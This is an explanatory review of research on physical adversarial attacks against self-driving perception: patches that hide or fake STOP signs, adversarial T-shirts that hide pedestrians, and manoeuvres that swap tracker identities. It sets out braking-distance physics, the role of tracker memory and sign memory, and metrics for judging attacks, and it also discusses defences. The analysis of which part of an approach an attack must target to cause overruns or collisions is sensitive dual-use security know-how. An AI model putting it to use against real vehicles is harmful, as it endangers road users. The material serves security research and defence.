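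Wang, Man and colleagues showed in December 2025 that an attacker can confuse a tracker without causing detection errors. A pedestrian walks close to another and changes speed, so the tracker's constant-speed predictions fit the wrong person and it swaps their identities. In the CARLA simulator, with perfect boxes as input, this worked in every scenario against SORT. Against five other trackers, it worked in 45% to 85% of runs in the two driving scenarios. Without an attack, crossing pedestrians caused such errors in 2% to 16% of runs. People who tried the manoeuvres in front of a real car succeeded less often, in at most 45% of attempts. Nearly all of these attempts failed against StrongSORT, a tracker that also compares appearance. A swapped identity gives the prediction module the wrong movement history, but the researchers did not test whether this would make a car brake or swerve.

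Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, also stop at the tracker. They altered camera images in CARLA and scored four trackers by multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / true objects.

In the worst case MOTA fell to −772.6%, meaning there were almost nine times as many errors as true objects. Most of the errors came from small false boxes. In a variant that added one fixed pattern to every frame, the detectors mostly labelled these boxes as birds or chairs. Wu and colleagues point out that driving systems often filter out such boxes because they mainly track vehicles. An attack that produces a very low tracking score may therefore have little effect on how the car drives.

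## Braking distance: where on the approach a miss matters

Losing track of a STOP sign changes what the car does only if the car could still have acted on the information. If the tracker loses the sign at 40 m and recovers it at 25 m, a car at 25 mph can still stop at the line, because 25 m is longer than its braking distance. If the tracker first confirms the sign at 8 m, which is shorter than the braking distance, the car overruns the line however reliably the detector finds the sign after that.

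### The minimum braking distance

Suppose that a car drives at speed v and brakes with a constant deceleration a. It stops after v/a seconds. Its speed falls evenly during that time, so it averages v/2, and the car covers

d = (v/2) · (v/a) = v²/2a.

The distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 35 mph needs almost twice as much road as one at 25 mph. In their 2023 study of STOP-sign attacks, Wang and colleagues used two decelerations, 6.0 m/s² as the most a car can manage and 3.4 m/s² as a safe rate for ordinary driving:

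| Speed | Metres per second | Distance at 6.0 m/s² | Distance at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 11.2 | 10.4 m | 18.4 m |
| 30 mph | 13.4 | 15.0 m | 26.5 m |
| 35 mph | 15.6 | 20.4 m | 36.0 m |

The formula leaves out the distance the car travels before the brakes act. In the 0.2 seconds that Apollo's tracker takes to confirm a sign, a car at 35 mph covers 3.1 m, so the detector has to start finding the sign by about 23.5 m rather than 20.4 m. Each additional 0.1 seconds of delay in the software or the brakes adds 1.6 m.

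### The system-critical range

Wang and colleagues define the system-critical range as the part of the approach that decides the outcome. It extends from the minimum braking distance to the distance at which the detector begins to find an unaltered sign. Farther away, hiding the sign makes no difference because the detector would have missed it anyway. For YOLO v5 and a car at 35 mph, the range runs from about 20 m to about 35 m. At 25 mph, it begins at about 10 m.

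The tracker also affects the far end. To erase a track before the car has to brake, an attack must cause R misses in a row, and the car keeps moving while they accumulate. At η frames a second, the run of misses has to begin by

D = v²/2a + R · v/η.

At 35 mph and 6.0 m/s² this gives 25 m for R = 6 and 52 m for R = 40. Wang and colleagues assumed a tracker with a long memory, because an attacker may not know the real settings. D then exceeds the maximum distance at which most of their detectors could detect the sign, so they used the detector's limit instead.

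They also argue that detections inside the braking distance hardly matter. This is true if the car has not yet started to brake, since it can no longer stop in time. But a car that is already braking may still need the tracker to keep the sign. In the planner that Shen and colleagues built for their 2022 survey, the car accelerated again if the tracker lost the sign. Stopping from 25 mph at 6.0 m/s² takes 1.9 seconds. Without any new detections, a tracker with R = 40 would keep the sign for that long, but one with R = 6 would drop it after 0.3 seconds. Misses close to the sign can therefore matter when R is small.

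### Three attacks in 45 conditions

Shen and colleagues included a case study in their survey because none of the papers on STOP-sign attacks had tested a whole driving stack. They simulated a straight city road at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, and ran each of the 45 combinations ten times. The tracker used H = 4 and R = 40, and the planner began to brake when the sign was within the distance needed to stop at 3.4 m/s². They built three versions of the stack. The first took the distance to the sign from a map, the second estimated it from the sign's apparent size, and the third combined the camera's detections with a map that already listed the sign.

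They tested ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB. They could not reproduce SIB at its published strength, so they simulated it by randomly dropping detections at the rates reported in the original paper, which ranged from 32% to 94% for distances of 5 to 25 m. Light and weather therefore could not affect SIB in this test.

RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the line, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph, although all three attacks scored well against the detector. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m in every condition. At 10 mph, each attack hid the sign in 100% of its best fifty consecutive frames. At that speed, ShapeShifter made the car drive through without stopping in every run with two of the three driving-system variants. The variant that still stopped presumably had the sign in its map.

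Braking distance and tracker memory together explain why only the slowest car failed. The table applies the formula for D to the study's settings and sets the result beside ShapeShifter's scores at noon in sunny weather:

| Speed | Braking distance at 3.4 m/s² | Misses must begin by | Success within 10 m | Success within 20 m | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.9 m | 11.9 m | 91.3% | 78.8% | 100% |
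| 15 mph | 6.6 m | 20.0 m | 99.8% | 82.2% | 0% |
| 20 mph | 11.8 m | 29.6 m | 100% | 87.8% | 0% |
| 25 mph | 18.4 m | 40.7 m | 100% | 88.0% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 26.5 m | 53.3 m | 100% | 88.7% | 0% |

At 10 mph, the forty consecutive misses could all occur in the last 12 m, where ShapeShifter worked well. At 15 mph, the misses had to begin 20 m from the sign, but the detector still found the sign in some frames between 10 and 20 m, and a single detection resets the count. Close to the sign, ShapeShifter succeeded more often at 30 mph than at 10 mph, but by then the car was already braking.

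A best rate of 100% over fifty frames may not be enough to delete a track that survives 39 misses, because those frames may lie where the detector could not yet have detected the sign. The result also depends on how long the tracker keeps a track without detections. A tracker with Apollo's R of 6 would have dropped the sign much sooner, but Shen and colleagues did not test such a setting.

### Filmed detection rates in a simulated car

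The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which shares several authors with the survey, replaced simulated images with detection rates measured from video of a real road. The team drove a car through a simulated San Francisco at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and the software randomly kept or dropped the sign's true position according to those rates.

They chose the strongest published attack for each of four detectors and added a second one for YOLO v3. Averaged over the approach, the attacks hid the sign in the following shares of frames:

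- RP2 against YOLO v2: 71.2%
- FTE against YOLO v3: 53.3%
- SIB against YOLO v3: 53.1%
- FTE against YOLO v5: 41.0%
- SIB against Faster R-CNN: 5.2%

Each combination of attack and speed had ten runs from different starting positions. The car never crossed the stop line in any of them.

This zero result covers only speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an untouched sign. YOLO v2 detected an untouched sign in 31% of frames between 15 and 20 m and in no frames from farther away. A car at 30 mph has to start braking at 15 m, so it would often brake too late even without an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded 30 and 35 mph for YOLO v2 and 35 mph for YOLO v3 when they later compared old and new attacks. This left only one speed at which RP2, which had the highest average, was tested fairly.

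### SIB at 30 mph

A car at 30 mph moves 67 cm between frames and must start braking by the time it is 15 m from the sign. YOLO v3 normally starts detecting the sign reliably at about 25 m, so the tracker has about 15 frames to confirm it.

SIB hid the sign completely beyond 25 m, but an untouched sign was also hard to detect there. Between 25 and 20 m, SIB lowered the detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2%. If the tracker requires four consecutive detections, it would confirm the sign in this stretch in only about 6% of approaches. Between 20 and 15 m, however, the detector found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames, and seven or eight frames at that rate nearly always include four detections in a row. The tracker would then keep the sign, because the detector found it in every frame between 15 and 5 m. SIB's average of 53.1% came almost entirely from distances at which the car did not yet need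 to detect the sign.

The margin was smaller than a count of zero in ten runs would imply. If every frame is an independent draw and H is 4, the tracker fails to confirm the sign before 15 m in roughly 6% to 10% of approaches, so ten runs could easily include no such failure. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the same calculation predicts frequent overruns for an untouched sign with YOLO v2 at 25 mph, where the simulated car always stopped. The car seems to have had some extra margin in either the tracker or the brakes.

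### What the random draws leave out

The simulated car received either a perfectly placed sign or no sign. A real detector also produces boxes that are too large, too small or slightly misplaced, which can distort the distance estimate or prevent a match with the track. The method also assigned one rate to each 5 m stretch, although detection may improve considerably between 20 m and 15 m.

Treating each frame as an independent draw is a more serious weakness, because real misses cluster. A miss rate of 50% in filmed frames could come from scattered misses on every approach, or from a detector that sees the sign throughout half the approaches and never in the rest.

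This simplification can distort the result in either direction. Once the tracker has the sign, treating frames as independent draws understates the attack's effect. SIB caused misses in 9.6% of frames between 20 and 15 m. At that rate, six consecutive misses would almost never happen if frames were independent, but they could if sunlight hit the sign during that stretch.

If the tracker has yet to confirm the sign, independent draws overestimate the attack, because they scatter the detections and make the four in a row needed for confirmation too rare. One of Wang and colleagues' improved attacks left YOLO v5 with a detection rate of 52.8% between 20 and 15 m. At 30 mph, independent draws produce four detections in a row in only about one approach in five, which is consistent with the simulated car crossing the line in 80% of runs. If the detector instead detected the sign throughout 52.8%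 of approaches and never in the others, the car would cross the line in about 47%. The study may therefore have underestimated the old attacks and overestimated the new ones.

### Gentler braking

Wang and colleagues also varied the brakes and the tracker, using FTE against YOLO v5 at 35 mph. "Original" in the table is the attack as first published, and "improved" is the version redesigned for the system-critical range:

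| Tracker settings (H, R) | Original, 3.4 m/s² | Original, 6.0 m/s² | Improved, 3.4 m/s² | Improved, 6.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (4, 6) | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Autoware.AI (3, 5) | 50% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Research tracker (4, 40) | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The original attack still never caused a violation with hard braking, but with gentle braking it caused violations under all three trackers. The long-memory tracker gave no obvious protection because the difficulty at this speed was confirming the sign in time, and a longer memory only helps once a track exists.

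These violations contradict the paper's summary that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole car, but they do not show how much harm the attack did. A car braking at 3.4 m/s² from 35 mph needs 36 m to stop. YOLO v5 detected an untouched sign in only 25% of frames between 35 and 40 m, and in none beyond that. The car might often have stopped too late even without the attack, and Wang and colleagues report no benign runs at this setting.

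The 3.4 m/s² setting more likely determined when the planner began to brake, as it did in the 2022 case study, than how hard the car could brake. The original attack left no detections beyond 35 m, so a car that could brake no harder than 3.4 m/s² would have crossed the line every time.

### Hidden pedestrians

The same team tested an attack on pedestrian detection, a printed T-shirt pattern that another group had published in 2020. They filmed it, injected the detection rates in the same way, and counted the runs in which the car hit the pedestrian. Each cell again had ten runs:

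| Speed | YOLO v2, original | YOLO v2, improved | YOLO v3, original | YOLO v3, improved | YOLO v5, original | YOLO v5, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

The original T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the improved one in 82%. An attack designed only to fool a detector could therefore cause crashes in the same simulated stack where the STOP-sign attacks had failed.

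The collision rate rose with how often the pattern hid the pedestrian just before the car had to brake. Against YOLO v3, the original pattern hid the pedestrian in 4% of frames between 10 and 15 m, 32% between 15 and 20 m and 76% between 20 and 25 m. These are the stretches just before a car at 25, 30 and 35 mph, respectively, has to brake, and the collision rates at those speeds were 0%, 50% and 80%. The pattern could cause collisions at the higher speeds without working at close range, because a faster car has to start braking farther away.

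Two omissions make the 47% hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report no runs with an ordinary T-shirt, so some of the collisions may be due to a weak detector, particularly YOLO v2, which also had trouble with distant signs. The simulated car also used only a camera. Lidar and radar help more with a person in the road than with a STOP sign, and the team suggests checking the camera against them as a possible defence.

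### Attacks aimed at the critical range

Wang and colleagues tested whether the old attacks failed because of their design. They recomputed the patterns using only the sign sizes that occur within the critical range, weighted by the 1/s² rule, and called the result SysAdv. Over the six combinations of detector and speed in which the car stopped for an untouched sign, the violation rate rose from 0% to an average of about 72%. Weighting the sizes alone gave 20%, and restricting the range alone gave 28%.

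The rise in the per-frame scores was much smaller. The average over the whole approach rose by a third, while the average within the critical range more than doubled. The table compares both averages with the violation rate. It also lists the success rate in the 5 m stretch just before the car has to brake, which is 10 to 15 m at 25 mph, 15 to 20 m at 30 mph and 20 to 25 m at 35 mph:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Whole approach | Critical range | Last 5 m before braking | Violations |
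|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2, original | 25 mph | 71.2% | 33.1% | 23.8% | 0% |
| RP2, YOLO v2, improved | 25 mph | 87.8% | 84.6% | 88.0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, original | 30 mph | 53.3% | 33.8% | 12.7% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, improved | 25 mph | 70.4% | 65.6% | 34.7% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, improved | 30 mph | 70.4% | 65.6% | 94.0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, original | 35 mph | 41.0% | 26.6% | 11.8% | 0% |
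| FTE, YOLO v5, improved | 25 mph | 62.3% | 57.4% | 4.3% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, improved | 30 mph | 62.3% | 57.4% | 47.2% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, improved | 35 mph | 62.3% | 57.4% | 93.4% | 100% |

The average over the whole approach is a poor guide. It puts the original RP2, which caused no violations, above the improved FTE against YOLO v5, which caused violations in every run at 35 mph. Success within the critical range puts these two in the right order, but it has limits of its own. The improved FTE has a single score of 57.4% against YOLO v5, and the car crossed the line in 0%, 80% or 100% of runs depending on its speed. (A further change to the pattern raised the 0% at 25 mph to 10%.)

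How the team computed the range explains part of this. Their printed averages match averages taken over 5–20 m for YOLO v2, 5–30 m for YOLO v3 and 5–35 m for YOLO v5, regardless of speed. A car at 35 mph can no longer stop in time once it is within 20 m, so much of the average covers distances where a miss no longer affects whether the car stops in time.

An attack's success rate in the last 5 m before braking predicts the outcome best. Among all the STOP-sign attacks run with hard braking, including those with only one of the two changes, none with a success rate below 13% in that stretch caused a violation. Every attack above 45% caused violations in at least 80% of runs. Between those two rates, the violation rate varied from 0% to 40%. Part of this agreement comes from the simulation's design, because the simulator drew its misses from the same success rates. Only a test with a real detector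 running in the car could show whether the rule holds outside the simulation.

### Tests since 2024

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment. Wang, Luo and colleagues presented the signs and videos at a symposium in February 2024, with the same results (*Demo*). More recent studies test parts of the argument with other cars and attacks.

In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) show how much the stopping point depends on the braking rule. They placed altered STOP signs in the CARLA simulator, using patterns modelled on published attacks. The car approached at 85 km/h (53 mph) and braked at a constant rate once the detector's confidence passed a threshold. It stopped about 4 m before an untouched sign and about 10 m beyond one with a pattern based on the 2017 work of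 Lu, Sibai and Fabry. The extra 14.6 m corresponds to a delay of about 0.6 seconds at the approach speed.

This does not refute the 2023 result of zero. The car was travelling at 85 km/h, much faster than traffic on most roads with STOP signs, and braking from that speed at 6.0 m/s² takes 46 m. Romano Martinez and colleagues also do not describe a tracker. When they let the car calculate the deceleration it needed, a = v²/2d, and brake accordingly, it stopped 7 m before the altered sign, with the same pattern and detector as before.

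Some newer metrics measure how long a run of misses lasts but not where on the approach it occurs. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) scores a patch by the longest time that the detector completely misses a pedestrian. In a filmed approach from 20 m, YOLO v4-tiny missed a pedestrian with a printed patch for more than two seconds, from 4 m away until the collision. This metric improves on an average because it would reveal a run long enough to delete a track. But a car that takes over two seconds to cover 4 m is moving at less than 5 mph. At 25 mph, the last 4 m take about a third of a second, and the car would have had to brake more than 6 m before the point where the misses began.

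Distance also matters for appearing attacks, because a car has to detect a false sign early enough to react to it. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the detector recognised a false STOP sign made with the SIB method only from about 15 m, and the vehicle never stopped for it. A newer attack worked from 30 m and made the vehicle stop in every trial. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which studies patterns carried by pedestrians, also separates the number of false STOP-sign detections from the outcome for the car, and counts an attack as successful only if the false sign makes the car stop completely.

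Two studies from 2026 use hiding attacks to test defences. *RACF* (2026) examines misses after braking has begun. The experimenters waited until the detector had a stable view of the STOP sign, then covered the sign's image with a patch for between half a second and three seconds. They counted how often the car still stopped in 30 trials per setting. The outcome depended mainly on how much of the sign the patch covered, so they defined a strong attack as one that covered at least 90% of it. Hiding nearly the whole sign tests the car's memory of it more than the subtlety of the patch's pattern.

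Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, come closest to an outside test of SysAdv. They use it as one of the attacks against their defence, which combines several randomly varied detectors so that a pattern designed for one may fail on the others. They report that the defended car stopped safely in a simulator at signs with adversarial patches. They aimed to test the defence, not to check how often SysAdv defeats an unprotected car.

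Their measurements also show that a defence can reduce the distance left for braking. On an embedded computer, a single detector processed 66.9 frames a second, but ten detectors together processed 5.4. At that rate, a car at 35 mph travels 2.9 m between frames and almost 12 m over four consecutive detections. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a mode that normally runs one detector and adds the others when a tracked object suddenly disappears. This helps against an attack that begins late in the approach, but an attack that hides the sign from the start might never trigger the extra detectors, because the tracker would not have been following the sign.

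## Sign memory in production cars and the metrics built on it

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested printed attacks on cars sold to the public in the United States and found that some keep an undetected STOP sign in memory for at least a minute. A tracker with R = 40 running at 20 frames a second keeps one for two seconds. The study was posted in 2024 and presented at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025. A car with sign memory keeps a detected sign until it has passed the sign or finished reacting to it. A hiding attack on such a car therefore has to work for the whole approach, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

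### Thirty combinations on four car models

Wang and colleagues tested four car models with STOP signs and speed limit signs. They chose RP2, SIB and FTE because these were the only hiding attacks that had worked physically on detectors other than the one used to design them. They computed each pattern on either YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, public substitutes for the cars' own detectors. Three attacks and two substitutes give six patterns for each sign type. They tested 30 combinations in total, which implies five pairings of car and sign type, so not every car was tested with both types.

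The team drove each combination three times at 5 mph and watched the car's display. An attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the correct sign. Two of the 30 combinations, both on the same car, succeeded in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%.

The original papers' three transfer rates, given earlier, average 51.6%, but that is a share of frames, while the 6.67% is a share of drives. An attack that hid the sign in half the frames of every drive could score 50% by the first measure and zero by the second, because the car would still display the sign at some point in each drive.

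Two patterns designed without access to one car's software worked every time on that car, making it more vulnerable than the academic detectors. Their success did not carry over to the other cars. FTE's original paper reported success on a commercial car, and Wang and colleagues conclude that testing a single car model could not have revealed how little the attack generalises.

The researchers call these results "system-level", but the system is traffic sign recognition, which ends at the display. The tests did not measure whether a car braked. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers published a list of five models but tested only four of them, so readers can't match results to cars.

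### Showing a sign and taking it away

The team then tested the cars' memory directly by showing each car a sign for one second, hiding the sign and waiting 60 seconds. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign.

An ordinary tracker would need an R of 1,200 to do this at 20 frames a second. Wang and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which the car stores the sign's type and location until it has finished reacting to the sign. This design makes sense even without an attacker, because a lorry may block the sign, or the sign may be outside the camera's view while the car waits at the stop line.

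The same design also preserves mistakes. If the car has memorised a false sign, later frames without the sign do not necessarily correct it.

### From per-frame rates to SysHA and SysAA

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect by dividing a car's approach into two stretches. An attack that fails in every frame of the first stretch and succeeds in every frame of the second has an average success rate of 50%. A hiding attack with these rates fails completely because the car memorises the real sign in the first stretch, whereas an appearing attack always succeeds because the car memorises the false sign in the second.

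To extend this to any approach, they use the following quantities:

- d is the length of the approach and v is the car's speed.
- t is the memory time, the minimum time the car needs to memorise a detected sign. During this time it covers a distance of vt, called a memory segment.
- m = d/(vt) is the number of memory segments in the approach, and therefore the number of chances the car has to memorise the sign.
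- n is the number of equal stretches in which the experimenters measured the attack.
- fᵢ is the per-frame success rate of a hiding attack in stretch i, and gᵢ is that of an appearing attack.

Suppose first that m = n, so that each measured stretch is one memory segment. The model treats fᵢ as the probability that the car fails to memorise the sign in stretch i. A hiding attack must succeed in every stretch, so if the stretches are independent, its probability of success is f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ.

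If m and n differ, each measured stretch contains m/n memory segments, and its rate enters the product m/n times:

SysHA = f₁^(m/n) · f₂^(m/n) · … · fₙ^(m/n).

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every memory segment. The probability of failure in one segment is 1 − gᵢ, so

SysAA = 1 − (1 − g₁)^(m/n) · (1 − g₂)^(m/n) · … · (1 − gₙ)^(m/n).

### RP2 worked through

RP2 hid the STOP sign from YOLO v2 at the following rates:

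| Distance to the sign | Frames in which RP2 hid it |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 m | 41.8% |
| 5 to 10 m | 10.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 23.8% |
| 15 to 20 m | 65.4% |
| 20 to 25 m | 99.9% |
| 25 to 30 m | 100% |

The average is 56.8%. A car at 25 mph covers 11.2 m a second, so with a memory time of 0.45 seconds it covers about 5 m per memory segment. Then m = n = 6, all the exponents equal 1, and

SysHA = 0.418 × 0.100 × 0.238 × 0.654 × 0.999 × 1.000 = 0.0065, or 0.65%.

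The stretch between 5 and 10 m alone limits the result to at most 10%. An appearing attack with the same six rates would have a SysAA of 100%, because it would always succeed between 25 and 30 m.

The published figures are less extreme:

| Attack and detector | Average per-frame rate | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

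For RP2, the formula gives 6.6% if the memory segments are about 9.3 m long, or 0.83 seconds of memory at 25 mph. FTE's result also suggests segments longer than 5 m. FTE hid the sign in only 3% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so with 5 m segments its SysHA could not exceed 3%.

SysHA also largely removes the effect of distant misses that inflated RP2's average. YOLO v2 rarely missed an untouched sign within 10 m, so its SysHA is close to zero.

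Wang and colleagues also applied the new metrics to older claims. When they tested hiding attacks on detectors the attacks weren't designed for, SysHA was only about 13%. Some design changes that had raised the per-frame rate by more than 20 points raised SysHA by only one point. By the old metric, a hiding attack could look easier than an appearing attack from the same earlier paper, but by the new metrics it was much harder.

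A large improvement in RP2's average rate can raise SysHA by only a few percentage points. If the pattern hid the sign in every frame between 10 and 20 m, the average would rise from 56.8% to 75.3%. With 5 m segments, SysHA would rise from 0.65% to 4.2%, because the detector would still find the sign in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 m.

### Why hiding becomes harder than appearing

Wang and colleagues argue that hiding is at least as hard as appearing if both attacks have the same per-frame rates, so that gᵢ = fᵢ. With two stretches and two memory segments, there are four possible outcomes, whose probabilities add up to 1:

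f₁f₂ + f₁(1 − f₂) + (1 − f₁)f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 1.

The first term is SysHA, and the last is the probability that an appearing attack fails. SysAA is therefore the sum of the first three terms. It equals SysHA plus the middle two terms, which cannot be negative, so it is never lower than SysHA. The middle terms cover the cases where the attack works in one stretch but not the other, which is enough to plant a false sign but not to hide a real one.

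The paper's proof uses an expansion of this kind, which is exact only if m = n. Otherwise the terms have exponents of m/n, and they no longer add up to 1. The conclusion still holds whenever there is at least one memory segment, but it needs a different argument. Let a be the geometric mean of the rates fᵢ (the nth root of their product) and b the geometric mean of the failure rates 1 − fᵢ. Then

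SysHA = a^m and SysAA = 1 − b^m.

A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average. The averages of fᵢ and 1 − fᵢ add up to 1, so the geometric means a and b add up to at most 1. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power of 1 or more cannot increase it, so a^m + b^m is also at most 1, which means SysHA ≤ SysAA.

With less than one memory segment (m < 1), SysHA can be higher than SysAA instead of lower. For example, if every rate is 50% and m = 0.5, SysHA is 71% and SysAA is 29%. An m below 1 would mean that the car passes the sign before it can memorise it. At 65 mph, a car covers 30 m in about one second, so this would happen over that distance if memorising a sign took more than a second.

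The paper also mentions a gap of 93.8 percentage points between the two metrics. This is the maximum for five segments, and it occurs at a per-frame rate of 50%:

| Per-frame rate in all five segments | SysHA | SysAA | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% | 41.0 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% | 93.8 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% | 41.0 |
| 99% | 95.1% | 100% | 4.9 |

The car's memory has little effect on an attack that nearly always works, helping it slightly if it plants a sign and hurting it slightly if it hides one. The maximum gap between the success rates of the two kinds of attack rises from 50 percentage points with two segments to 99.8 with ten.

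### Does memory explain why the attacks failed?

Wang and colleagues call sign memory one potential major factor in the low success rate of attacks on production cars. Their results give mixed support for this explanation. The one car without sign memory resisted every attack, so something else must have protected it, and both successful attacks were on a car with sign memory.

Those successes show that memory alone does not protect a car, but they are consistent with the model. A car cannot remember a sign it never detects, so if a pattern hides the sign in every frame, SysHA is 100% with or without memory.

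The scoring of the runs makes the comparison harder still. If the car without memory displayed the sign briefly and then lost it, an observer could still count the attack as a failure, which gives that car the same advantage as memory would. The 30 combinations therefore cannot separate the effect of memory from that of the detector. The display gives one result per run and does not show how many frames the attack spoiled inside the car.

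A simpler explanation is that the patterns did not fool most of the cars' detectors in the first place. When Wang and colleagues tried the three attacks on other public detectors, the attacks hid the sign in only about 39% of frames on average. A production car's detector may differ even more from the substitutes. For speed limit signs, a car may also be able to check its camera's reading against a map.

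The low speed also made the sign harder to hide. A car takes 13.4 seconds to cover 30 m at 5 mph, compared with 2.7 seconds at 25 mph, so it gets five times as many chances to memorise the sign. With a memory time of one second, an attack has to hide the sign at a constant rate of about 77% to succeed in half of all approaches at 25 mph, and about 95% at 5 mph. The formula therefore predicts that hiding attacks succeed more often at higher speeds. Repeating the 30 combinations at 25 mph would test this prediction, although three runs per combination would be too few to detect small differences.

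### The unknown memory time

Manufacturers do not publish t, which has a large effect on the result, but the show-and-remove experiment gives an upper limit. Three cars memorised a sign shown for one second, so t was at most one second for those cars under those conditions.

Experiments with projected and displayed images suggest that some systems react faster. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed brief images of signs and people to a Tesla Model X and to the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device. According to their summary, the Tesla stopped for a STOP sign that appeared in a billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds. The security company Kaspersky, describing the same research, gives thresholds of 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye device and about 400 for the Tesla.

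In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement*, Nassi and colleagues (2021) put a STOP sign into nine consecutive frames of an advertisement, lasting 500 milliseconds in total, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of a campus road. Even at a deceleration of 6.0 m/s², a car loses only about 7 mph in half a second, so unless the Tesla was driving very slowly, it must have continued to brake after the sign disappeared.

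That is some evidence of memory, but an ordinary tracker could also have kept the sign for another second or two. These experiments measured how long an image had to be visible before the car reacted, and a car may take longer to store a sign's location than to start braking for it. They also used hardware from 2020 or earlier.

Applied to RP2 at 25 mph, this range of times gives very different results:

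| Memory time | Distance covered | Memory segments in 30 m | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 s | 1.4 m | 21.5 | practically 0% |
| 0.4 s | 4.5 m | 6.7 | 0.36% |
| 0.5 s | 5.6 m | 5.4 | 1.1% |
| 1 s | 11.2 m | 2.7 | 10.5% |

RP2 looks weak at every setting, but its SysHA is almost thirty times as high at one setting (10.5%) as at another (0.36%). A published SysHA or SysAA is therefore hard to interpret without the speed and memory time used to calculate it.

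A car that takes longer to memorise signs is harder to deceive with a false sign but more likely to miss a real one, so a designer who sets the memory time has to balance the two risks. For attacks that work in 50% of frames throughout a 30 m approach at 25 mph, increasing the memory time from 0.5 to 2 seconds raises SysHA from 2.4% to 39% and lowers SysAA from 97.6% to 61%.

### Independent segments

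Both formulas multiply probabilities, which is correct only if success in one segment is independent of success in the next. But weather, sunlight and the condition of the print affect every segment of an approach. Suppose an attack always works on cloudy days and never on sunny ones, and half of all days are cloudy. Its per-frame success rate is 50% in every segment. With five segments, SysHA is 3.1% and SysAA is 96.9%, but the true success rate is 50% for both hiding and appearing.

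Real attacks probably fall between these extremes. Where conditions persist along the road, SysHA is too low and SysAA is too high, so the metrics exaggerate the difference between hiding and appearing attacks.

The model also assumes that the per-frame rate applies to each segment as a whole. A memory time of 0.45 seconds covers nine frames at 20 frames a second. If an attack hides the sign in half of them, independently from frame to frame, its success depends on how many detections the car needs to memorise the sign. The attack succeeds in 99.8% of segments if the car needs nine detections in a row, but in only 0.2% if a single detection is enough. The formula uses 50%, which amounts to assuming that all nine frames in a segment always have the same outcome, while the outcomes of neighbouring segments are independent.

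### Detections that come too late

SysHA counts an attack as failed whether the car detects the sign at 3 m or at 30 m. The car may well display the sign in both cases, but at 25 mph it needs 10.4 m to stop even when braking hard, so a detection at 3 m is too late for it to stop before the sign.

The 2023 study of simulated cars shows how much this matters. Its rates for the original RP2 pattern agree with the six in the table above. The version recomputed with realistic sign sizes worked far more often between 10 and 20 m, but the published averages imply that it worked in only about 9% of frames within 10 m. With 5 m memory segments, the two versions compare as follows:

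| RP2 pattern | SysHA, 0 to 30 m | Same product, 10 to 30 m only | Simulated car overran the line at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65% | 15.5% | 0 of 10 runs |
| Recomputed | about 0.4% | about 50% | 9 of 10 runs |

SysHA ranks the two patterns in the wrong order. The recomputed pattern scores lower because the detector finds the sign more often at close range, where the car can no longer stop in time. Leaving out the last 10 m corrects the order, but not the size of the difference. The simulated car used a tracker instead of a permanent sign memory, but memory would not have helped it stop for a sign it first detected too late.

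SysHA therefore estimates whether a car will display the sign before passing it. To estimate whether the car will stop, the product should include only the stretches the car covers before it reaches the minimum braking distance.

### A later use of the metrics

Sign memory has influenced how researchers test appearing attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, from November 2025, shares two authors with the NDSS study. It presents DiffSign, an attack that uses an image generator to make pictures that detectors mistake for signs. The team tested it on two production cars, driving past each picture ten times while an observer in the back watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. Otherwise, a car that had memorised the false sign on one run could have displayed it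 again on the next, and the team would have counted the same success twice.

DiffSign made the cars display a false sign in 97% of runs, far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks in the NDSS study. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the two studies used different patterns, cars and signs. One of the two cars could not recognise STOP signs, so the team used a false 5 km/h speed limit sign and, on the other car, a "Children Crossing" sign.

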